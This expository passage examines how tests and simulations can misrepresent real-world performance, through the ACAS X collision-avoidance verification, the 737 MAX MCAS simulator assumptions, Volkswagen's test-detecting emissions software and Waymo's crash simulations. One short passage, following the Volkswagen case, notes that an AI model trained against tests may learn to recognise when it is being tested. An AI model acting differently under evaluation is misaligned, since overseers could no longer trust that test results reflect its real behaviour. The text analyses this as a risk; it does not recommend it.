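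Accuracy matters most where two options have nearly the same score. If the table gives a left turn a score of 10.0 and a right turn 10.1, an error of 0.2 could reverse the advice. A much larger error would not change the advice where one option is clearly better. The 2018 researchers therefore trained the networks to preserve the best advisory as well as to approximate the scores. The networks performed as well as the table in simulations, but they represented it poorly in some regions, so the researchers changed the training to improve the fit.

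A simulation tests only some of the inputs a network may receive, while formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a chosen range. In these networks, each hidden neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once a verification program fixes which neurons output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, so the program has to rule out huge numbers of them at once.

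One property that such a program could check, in an example from Katz and colleagues, is that the network always advises climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. But in the simplified tables that they and Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, the best choice is sometimes to give no advice, because the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude or it is too late for advice to help. A network that copied such a table perfectly would fail the check, and engineers would have to decide whether the table or the property was wrong.

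As with other software, a proof covers only what somebody has written down. A network may give the right answer for the position it receives when the sensor has measured that position wrongly. A proof that the network advises a climb also does not show that the climb will prevent a collision. That depends on how the pilot and the other aircraft respond, so engineers still need the encounter model.

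### Flight tests and approval

The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests during development. By the 3/p rule, even 279 independent encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 1%. The scripted encounters were also easier than dangerous ones, because the test aircraft had to stay safely apart. The team used the flights to check and update its simulations, get pilots' opinions of the alerts and find performance problems.

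Airline pilots normally fly with a collision-avoidance system in ordinary traffic once it is more mature. ACAS Xa's operational evaluation lasted nine months and led to changes in the first-stage alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Real flights were especially useful for the tracking software, which had been tested much less in simulation. EUROCONTROL says the advice to pilots had been tested on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but the tracking on only tens of thousands. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment had been in the tracking, and engineers took more than a year to detect and correct them.

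RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The FAA issued its technical standard for ACAS Xa in February 2020. The standards prescribe the logic that manufacturers implement in their own equipment, so regulators can assess the same advice across all equipment.

European and American regulators have accepted simulation as major evidence for a computed table, but this does not settle how they should approve a neural network. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop ACAS X, regard the table as a significant step towards certifying more complex decision-making software. They argue that machine learning will require new regulatory processes that cover the whole system in which the software operates. For a collision-avoidance network, this would mean examining the sensors, the pilot's response and the simulated encounters,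 as well as how well the network agrees with the table.

### When the encounter model is wrong

The 2012 tests showed the effect of leaving a common situation out of the model. Aircraft often approach parallel runways side by side, but the designers had not explicitly included these approaches in the model used to compute the table, because they are rarely dangerous unless somebody makes a mistake. ACAS X issued 40% fewer advisories than TCAS overall, but 38% more during these approaches. The designers discovered this because they had a separate set of test encounters for parallel approaches.

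EUROCONTROL checked its own model by having experts judge whether the encounters were realistic and by comparing the encounters' statistics with radar data and an earlier European model. Egis Avia, a French company, and Lincoln Laboratory also ran samples through their own simulators. These checks could catch programming errors and unrealistic flight paths, but Lincoln Laboratory had developed the American model that EUROCONTROL adapted, so its check was not fully independent.

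Replaying recorded encounters is a stronger test because the flight paths come from real aircraft. EUROCONTROL did this for alerts and disruption to traffic, and the results sometimes contradicted the model. With ACAS Xa, the number of encounters in which an aircraft strayed more than 300 feet from its path fell by 24% in the model but rose by 39% in the radar data. EUROCONTROL trusted the radar data on this point. It could not check collision risk the same way because the recordings contained too few dangerous encounters.

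Traffic also changes after researchers collect their data. Most of the European recordings were from 2015 and 2016, and the team did not model future traffic. EUROCONTROL notes that airliners now often fly higher than they did when researchers built the earlier models, and that descent speeds vary more. The recordings also included too few encounters between three or more aircraft to build a reliable European model of them.

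For these reasons, EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its service life. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory, so researchers can collect these messages and study what happened. Such monitoring revealed many of the unnecessary TCAS alerts that ACAS X was designed to avoid. But an aircraft sends no message when the system fails to issue an advisory, so to find close encounters like the 13 in which ACAS Xa gave no corrective advisory, researchers also have to search radar recordings of flights on which the system issued no advisory.

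## Boeing 737 MAX: simulator tests that left out the failure

When Boeing assessed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a new flight-control function for its 737 MAX airliner, it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond correctly within about four seconds. The designers of ACAS X, by contrast, modelled pilots with varying response times. Boeing had pilots experience an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and concluded that airline crews could handle one. Two aircraft later crashed after faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, killing 346 people.

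### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that they pushed the nose up when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Pilots tilt the same stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so it holds its height without constant pressure on the control column. The column moves the elevators, separate surfaces at the tail that also raise and lower the nose.

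The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, describes the original design of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS moved the stabiliser only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

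The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and a false reading from just one could activate MCAS. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during take-off. Alerts showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It later activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few activations. All 189 people aboard died in the crash.

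Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, reconstructed the end of the flight in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The captain had kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose back up each time it dropped. He then handed over to the first officer without mentioning this, and the first officer trimmed too little. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull, and the aircraft kept descending.

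Pilots can turn off electric power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches, which also stops MCAS. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change telling pilots to use these switches if a faulty sensor caused the nose to trim down, and to leave the power off for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right sensor's. Flight data suggest that the pilots did use the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was already badly out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they apparently turned the stabiliser's power back on. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people aboard died.

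### A moving stabiliser and nothing else wrong

Manufacturers use a functional hazard assessment to work out what would happen if a function failed and to rate how serious that would be. The ratings are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would leave the aircraft unable to continue flying and land safely. More serious ratings bring stricter safety requirements.

In late 2012, Boeing tested unintended MCAS activation with pilots in a full-motion engineering simulator. The test team moved the simulated stabiliser as fast as MCAS could, and by 0.6 degrees, the furthest MCAS could move it at the time. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the column get heavier and watch the nose drop. They could recover using the column alone, and Boeing rated the failure as "major".

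Boeing told the NTSB that these tests were about how pilots responded to the activation, whatever had caused it. The team therefore did not simulate a faulty sensor, and the test pilots got no stick shaker or alerts about airspeed or altitude. The moving stabiliser was their only problem, whereas the pilots on the accident flights were already dealing with several warnings before it moved. Even a perfectly realistic simulator would have given the same misleading result, because nobody had programmed the sensor failure into it.

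The tests also left out repeated activations, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported from the Indonesian findings. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing left them out because it had concluded that several activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would trim the aircraft fully after each. That report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

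That didn't happen on the Lion Air flight. After the captain handed over, one activation moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. The next activation therefore started almost two units lower than the one before. Each activation might have been manageable if the aircraft had been in trim when it began.

Boeing's analysis of combined failures across the whole aircraft might also have revealed the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It already counted this as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a single false reading requires only one failure, and it occurred on both accident flights. The JATR concluded that studying the worst case had not been enough to identify the dangers of this simpler one.

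Investigators later recreated the Lion Air flight in Boeing's engineering simulator. The pilots who flew the simulation said that calls from air traffic control significantly increased their workload. The simulator could therefore reproduce at least some of the pressure on the crew once investigators gave it the right scenario.

### Where the four seconds came from

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they correct a malfunction, because they know it is coming and would otherwise react too quickly. The wait is often one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. According to the JATR, manufacturers seem to have come to assume that airline pilots will respond within this time.

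MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. The assessment assumed that pilots could easily correct an error of that size. It also assumed that they would readily recognise the malfunction, could correct it without exceptional skill or strength, would re-trim immediately, and would follow the procedures they had memorised.

The JATR found no studies to support the FAA's times. It traced the three-second figure to guidance from at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second. FAA studies had found that private pilots can take many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. In a NASA study, airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

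The flight recorder data give a rough idea of how long the pilots took to respond in the accidents. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first ran for nine seconds, and the captain started trimming the nose back up about three seconds after it stopped, or 12 seconds after it began. The Lion Air pilots also trimmed only after the first activation had ended. The pilots may have pulled on the column sooner, but by the time either crew used the trim switches, the stabiliser had moved more than twice as far as it would have under the four-second assumption.

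Boeing's tests allowed for some delay. The KNKT records that the simulated stabiliser moved to MCAS's limit and beyond before the pilots began to recover, so a slow response to a single activation need not have been fatal. The danger arose when pilots took time to understand the problem and then only partly corrected it, while MCAS kept activating. The JATR warned that a runaway stabiliser can put an aircraft so far out of trim that the result is "hazardous or even catastrophic".

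In a test like this, both the simulator and the pilot are proxies. The pilots in Boeing's simulator stood in for airline pilots whose manuals and training did not mention MCAS. A test pilot who expects the stabiliser to move can show that recovery is physically possible, but not that a surprised crew will work out what to do.

The assumptions about pilots also affected how closely Boeing examined the failure. They led to the failure being rated "major", and according to the Indonesian findings quoted by AirInsight, that rating did not require a more rigorous analysis. Such an analysis might have shown that the assumptions were wrong.

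For steep manoeuvres outside the normal range of flight, Boeing rated the failure as hazardous, so its probability had to be below one in ten million. To meet this target, Boeing multiplied the probability that MCAS would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be outside the normal range. The probability of MCAS itself failing then only had to be below one in 10,000. The JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for calculating the risk of a system failure.

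### A stronger MCAS and an older analysis

During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft handled unacceptably at low speed when it was close to a stall. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. At high speeds, the limit rose only from 0.6 to 0.65 degrees.

When Boeing reassessed the hazard, pilots flew the full 2.5-degree activation at low speed in the simulator, and Boeing rated it as minor. The KNKT's detailed account of this assessment contradicts an AirlineRatings report that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. For high speeds, Boeing kept the earlier simulator results because neither the limit nor the aircraft's aerodynamics had changed much. It still rated the high-speed case as major, so the overall rating stayed the same.

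Keeping the high-speed results was defensible for a change of 0.05 degrees. But the new low-speed test had the same gaps as the old ones, and Boeing did not update the rest of its safety analysis to reflect the change. The system safety assessment, which covers what could cause a failure and how likely it is, was still based on a version of the software that operated only at high speeds. The JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any later version, including the one the FAA certified.

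The FAA was poorly placed to notice. Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe MCAS's low-speed function, and information about MCAS was scattered across several others. The FAA had also delegated approval of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Old evidence about the sensors had also become unreliable, although the sensors had not changed. Because the 737 MAX was a modified version of an existing aircraft, certification concentrated on the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensors were in neither group, but a false reading could now move the stabiliser as well as set off warnings. Boeing had carried over its assumptions about how pilots would respond without formally validating them again. The JATR recommended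 that regulators also examine the existing parts that can affect a change. Developers who update an AI model similarly have to decide which of their old test results still apply.

### A trim wheel that turned too easily

Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce the forces involved in moving the stabiliser by hand, as the JATR found when it tried the simulator in 2019. When pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, they have to move it by turning a wheel in the cockpit. This takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim.

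The flaw probably made no difference to Boeing's results if the simulator had it in 2012 and 2016, because the pilots recovered with the column and did not need the wheel. But if Boeing had tested repeated activations followed by a late power cut, pilots could have turned the wheel easily in the simulator and struggled with it in a real aircraft. Adding that scenario without fixing the wheel might therefore have given false reassurance. Even with an accurate wheel and a realistic scenario, tests in 2012 would not have shown what the stronger MCAS of 2016 would do.

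### Boeing's defence and the NTSB's recommendations

Boeing said that it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models and that these assumptions followed FAA guidance. The NTSB agreed that they were consistent with the rules and guidance in force. *Safety board*, an Associated Press article by Koenig and Krisher, also reports Boeing's position that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure.

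An earlier Lion Air flight partly supports this argument. The evening before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. After several activations, the captain used the cutout switches, and the crew landed safely. But these pilots had discussed the aircraft's recent problems with an engineer before take-off, which may have helped them. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including this one, responded as Boeing had assumed.

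In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted the same for other airliners, and asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require their installation.

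The FAA had known about the lack of good methods since at least 2002, when a joint study by the agency and the industry reported that nobody had a way to estimate how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design.

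## Volkswagen diesels: software that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because the engine software detected the test and kept the pollution controls fully on until it was over. Boeing's simulator tests, by contrast, misled people because nobody had programmed the sensor failure into them.

### A drive on rollers

Most countries test a car's exhaust in a laboratory before the model goes on sale. The car stands on rollers, so its wheels turn while the body stays still. A driver follows a speed profile, which sets the target speed at each moment, while instruments measure the exhaust. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues explain that the profiles are fixed and public so that anyone can repeat a test fairly. This means manufacturers also know exactly what the car will be doing during the test.

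The main American profile, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 31 minutes, covers 17.8 kilometres and reaches at most 91 kilometres per hour. Shorter profiles test hard acceleration and driving with the air conditioning on.

The case concerned emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and respiratory illness. The limit for these cars was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

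American rules also required tests of used cars, but these took place on rollers too. According to *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the rules required on-road emissions measurements for heavy lorries but not for cars.

### How the software detected the test

Contag and colleagues studied the programs and technical documents for the engine computer in Volkswagen's diesels. They found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the computer, created the software that detected tests, and that Volkswagen then enabled it. The software started in its clean mode if temperatures and air pressure were in a normal range. It then compared the distance the car had travelled with the distance it would have covered by then in each known test. Once the car's distance differed too much from that of every known test, the software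 switched to its settings for the road.

A motorway trip shows how easy this is. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 18 kilometres in ten minutes. The FTP-75 test takes 31 minutes to cover that distance, and the fastest American test covers about 13 kilometres in ten.

The software treated every drive as a test until something about the drive ruled that out, so the car sometimes ran cleanly in ordinary driving for longer than necessary. This did Volkswagen little harm, whereas failing to detect a real test could have exposed the scheme. Repeating the official test could not reveal that the car ran less cleanly in ordinary driving, because the software would treat each repeat as a test.

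The road settings made the car cheaper to run and maintain. Feeding some exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs a filter in the exhaust. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when it had to last 120,000. On the road, the software could recirculate less exhaust gas and change the fuel injection. Some Volkswagen models reportedly also injected less urea, a fluid that helps break down nitrogen oxides.

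### Measured on Californian roads

Researchers at West Virginia University took the measurements that led to Volkswagen's exposure, although they were not looking for cheating. European studies had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, wanted to test diesels sold in the United States, where limits were stricter. A timeline by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), says the aim was to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. The project had a small award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

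The team tested three diesel cars in 2013. It rented two and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had prepared them. The report calls them A, B and C. A and B had the same two-litre engine but different systems for removing nitrogen oxides, and C had a larger engine. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified A and B as Volkswagens.

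The researchers put portable instruments in each car and drove it on set routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also tested A and B on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. Dividing the average emissions that Thompson and colleagues report by the legal limit gives these multiples:

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-75 on rollers | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
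| Los Angeles motorway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles city streets | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Foothills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| San Diego city streets | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| San Francisco city streets | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

According to the report, car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and car B 5 to 20 times. The ranges allow for variation between runs. Car C stayed close to the limit except in the hills.

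The Los Angeles city route is the most telling comparison because it closely followed the streets on which engineers had based the original American test. Cars A and B met the limit when that drive was simulated on rollers, but emitted about twenty times the limit on nearly the same roads.

Hard driving doesn't explain the difference either. In the laboratory test with hard acceleration, which has a similar mix of speeds to the motorway route, car B emitted about 97% less than the limit. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. The instruments and passengers made the cars about 10% heavier than in the laboratory, far too little to account for a twentyfold excess. When the team ran the portable and laboratory instruments together on a European test cycle, the two sets of nitrogen oxide readings differed by only about 5%.

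The researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. They took the clean results on rollers as further confirmation that cars A and B had no malfunction, and warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements established that the test had failed to predict emissions on the road, but did not show why.

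### The admission

The team submitted its report in May 2014. The California regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then began their own investigations.

Volkswagen responded with a recall and told American customers that new software would fix their cars. But according to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), prosecutors alleged that the update used the steering wheel's angle to detect tests more accurately. Steering can help to identify a test because a car on rollers doesn't turn corners. Contag and colleagues found such a steering check in four versions of Volkswagen's software that apparently date from December 2014. In those versions, holding the wheel more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second could help to rule out a test.

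Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests.

On 18 September, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 American cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA later added larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit, bringing the American total to about 590,000, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen reported in *Diesel Issue* that around 11 million vehicles worldwide had noticeable differences between test and road results.

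In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties (Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*).

### When a gap between test and road is lawful

Most diesel cars in Europe also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. An article from the University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the limit. The manufacturers acknowledged the software that reduced the pollution controls but said it was exempt.

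American law bans "defeat devices", defined as devices that make pollution controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions include cases where the device protects the vehicle from damage or the official test already substantially includes those conditions. Software may therefore legally adjust the controls on a steep hill. The definition depends on what the device does and when, and doesn't include the designer's intent.

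A gap can also arise because the test is too easy. Thompson and colleagues calculated how strongly a car accelerates over a whole drive. The figure was 0.15 metres per second squared for the European test of the time, compared with 0.24 to 0.33 on their Californian routes. A manufacturer can tune a car to do well in the test's gentler driving without software that detects a test.

The gap between the legal limit and emissions on the road can grow even if the cars stay the same. Europe lowered its limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.18 grams per kilometre to 0.08. A car that emitted 0.72 grams per kilometre on the road would have gone from four times the limit to nine. If a manufacturer meets the new limit only on rollers, the official figure improves without any reduction in emissions on the road. The European research that prompted the Californian study had already found that tighter limits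 did not reduce emissions on the road by the same proportion.

But a laboratory test can predict one quantity well and another badly, even for the same car. On motorways, car A achieved 45 miles per gallon against an official 39, and car B achieved 44 against 40. In cities, A achieved 30 against 29, and B about 27 against 30. The official figures come from five driving profiles, including fast, hot and cold driving. Anyone who checked only the two Volkswagens' fuel consumption would have concluded that the laboratory represented the road quite well.

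### Taking the test onto the road

By 2014, a European Commission group was working on the problem. It considered testing cars on rollers with random speed profiles, and testing them on public roads with portable instruments. A random profile would defeat software that compares the car's progress with a list of known tests, but not the steering check, because the front wheels still point straight ahead on rollers.

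The group then prepared road tests for approving new cars. ICCT (2014) published measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, and nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the group. Road tests have since become part of European approval, though cars may exceed the laboratory limit on the road by a set margin, which the EU later tightened.

A margin is reasonable because road results vary. Car A emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on one motorway run and 0.81 on another, which included rush-hour traffic and a cycle in which the car burned soot out of its filter. Without a margin, a regulator might fail a car because of an unlucky trip. But a generous margin would also let through cars that are consistently too dirty.

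A road test is still a proxy, and its result depends on the route. Car C would probably have come close to passing in a city and failed badly in the hills. Car B averaged about six times the emissions limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, but it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so a regulator that tested only on such stretches would have approved it.

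The EPA made its tests less predictable. A week after the notice to Volkswagen, it told all manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported.

Investigators can also read the software. Contag and colleagues built a program that searches engine software for code that compares the car's driving with known driving profiles. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of the more than 900 software versions it analysed, taking less than two minutes per version on average. In 333 of the 406, at least one comparison was switched on.

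Their program looks only for that kind of detection. They studied the Fiat 500X by hand and found that its software cleaned the catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. They call this a defeat device too, because it keeps emissions low for about as long as a standard test lasts. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, but a timer doesn't need to detect one. Their program would miss the timer, though a longer drive would expose it.

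### Fitting a car to the test without meaning to

Volkswagen deliberately used software that detected tests, but a car can end up tuned to a test without anyone planning it. Suppose engineers try thousands of engine settings, discard those that fail a test with a top speed of 91 kilometres per hour, and keep the one that makes the soot filter last longest. Recirculating less exhaust gas above that speed helps the filter and does not affect the test result, so the search will favour settings that pollute more at high speed, even if no engineer wants or notices this.

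The same can happen when developers train an AI model against a set of tests. The model may even learn to recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

An older case falls between deliberate detection and this kind of accident. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose software fed the engine more fuel when the air conditioning was on. This stopped the engine from stalling but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Official tests at the time were done with the air conditioning off, so they missed the problem. Contag and colleagues class the software as a defeat device, although it solved a real engineering problem. General Motors had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars. American regulators now also test cars with the air conditioning on, in a laboratory heated to 35 °C.

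## Driverless cars: simulated driving compared with the road

A driverless car's dangerous mistakes are much rarer than Volkswagen's excess emissions, which showed up on almost any ordinary drive. Finding those mistakes by road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, so developers also look for them in simulations. Waymo has publicly described its simulation methods and now has a long road record to compare with them, though its own staff did much of the research. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says neither simulation nor actual driving would be enough on its own to show that its cars are ready.

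### Replaying a recorded drive

When Waymo tests a car with a trained operator on board, the operator sometimes takes over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company works out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it continue driving in simulation. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.

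The great advantage of a replay is that the other traffic is real, but that traffic can't react to what the simulated car does. Suppose the operator took over and drove on at 15 metres per second with a van following 15 metres behind. In the replay, the software brakes to a stop instead. The recorded van carries on and passes through the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked. Counting this as a crash would overstate the software's risk, but ignoring it would understate the risk, because needless braking does cause crashes. Waymo therefore simulates the other driver's response in such cases.

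The sensor data has a similar limit. Once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the camera images still show the street from that path. If a parked lorry hid a pedestrian from the real car, the recording can't show whether the simulated car would have seen the pedestrian.

### Traffic that reacts and scenes that never happened

In a closed-loop simulation, other road users respond to the driverless car and it responds to them, so the result depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. If they always brake in time, an aggressive driverless car looks safe. Waymo built its model of other road users from published studies and its own research, and in 2020 it expected its understanding of human behaviour to keep changing.

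*TeraSim* (2025) describes an academic simulator of this kind. Its developers used it to test the planning software from Autoware Universe, a driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of generated traffic. They estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 240 miles, which is about 2,000 times the human rate. They say this shows that the simulator can estimate crash rates. But either bad driving software or unrealistically hostile traffic could produce the same figure, and only driving on real roads could distinguish the two. By the 3/p rule, about 720 miles without a crash would be enough to cast doubt on a rate that high. The test also gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so it left out the errors a real car's sensors make.

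Developers can also generate whole scenes, which helps because recorded drives contain few crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which builds a crash in four stages: a road user forms an intention, notices the danger, reacts and collides. The researchers compared the reaction times, braking and mix of 16 crash types in its simulated crashes with those in real ones, and report that CrashSim matched them more closely than competing methods did. This is a good check on how realistic the scenes are, but it doesn't show that a driverless car would behave in them as it would on the road, or that it would have the same types of crashes as human drivers.

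### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo (2021) collected every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where its taxis operate. It excluded crashes that its cars would not face, such as those outside their operational design domain (the conditions in which they are meant to work). Engineers reconstructed the remaining crashes and simulated them with the Waymo system driving. In some runs the system replaced the initiator (the driver who set the crash in motion), and in others it replaced the responder (who had to react).

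9to5Google reports that Waymo's system avoided every crash in 52 simulated runs in which it replaced the driver who initiated the crash. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the system prevented 82% of crashes when it replaced the responding driver. All six authors worked for Waymo.

The first result is easy to believe and doesn't depend much on the quality of the simulation. If a driver caused a crash by running a red light, a car that stops at red lights would have avoided it. The 82% figure is more sensitive to errors in the simulation, because it depends on when the system would have noticed the other vehicle and how quickly it would have braked. An error of half a second in the reconstruction could turn a near miss into a collision.

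The study also gave the simulated system an advantage. Each crash had already killed somebody, so the system could hardly do worse than the people it replaced. A collection of fatal human crashes would also exclude situations that humans handle easily but the software handles badly.

### The attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo compares its system with a computer model of an attentive human driver because a good driver is harder to beat than one who has just crashed. The paper criticises earlier methods that ignored errors in detecting objects or accounted for them with a single correction factor, and calls for a simulation detailed enough to include them. Waymo can't repeat a large number of track tests for every software release, so it creates some of the scenarios entirely in simulation.

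The model covers only how a driver responds once a danger has appeared. Until then, it copies the Waymo car's behaviour, including its speed. That matters for a crash on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

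A rough calculation makes this plausible. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14. At 17 miles per hour, it covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so the Waymo car would only have had to brake 0.3 seconds sooner than the human.

But there were other children and a crossing guard nearby, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. If the model driver had approached at 12 miles per hour, with the same brakes and reaction time and the child appearing at the same distance, the car would have stopped before reaching her. This holds for any reaction time longer than a third of a second, as a human's would be. Waymo's comparison shows the benefit of its car's quick braking, but not whether 17 miles per hour was a sensible speed outside a school at drop-off time. The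 National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, is investigating how the system is meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits there.

### Making rare crashes common

A simulator that imitates ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling, which also helped to test ACAS X, makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the steps. Testers start with the probability p(x) of each situation x in real traffic and choose a more dangerous distribution q(x). They draw N situations from q, run the car in each and record I(x), which is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimated crash rate is

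(1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

In an invented example, other cars cut in front of a driverless car. One cut-in in 10,000 is dangerously close, and the driverless car crashes in 2% of those. The true rate is therefore two crashes per million cut-ins, so direct simulation would need an average of 500,000 runs to produce one crash.

Now the testers make half of all cut-ins dangerously close. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 are close and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of two crashes per million. Direct simulation would have needed 50 million runs to produce 100 crashes, which is 5,000 times as many.

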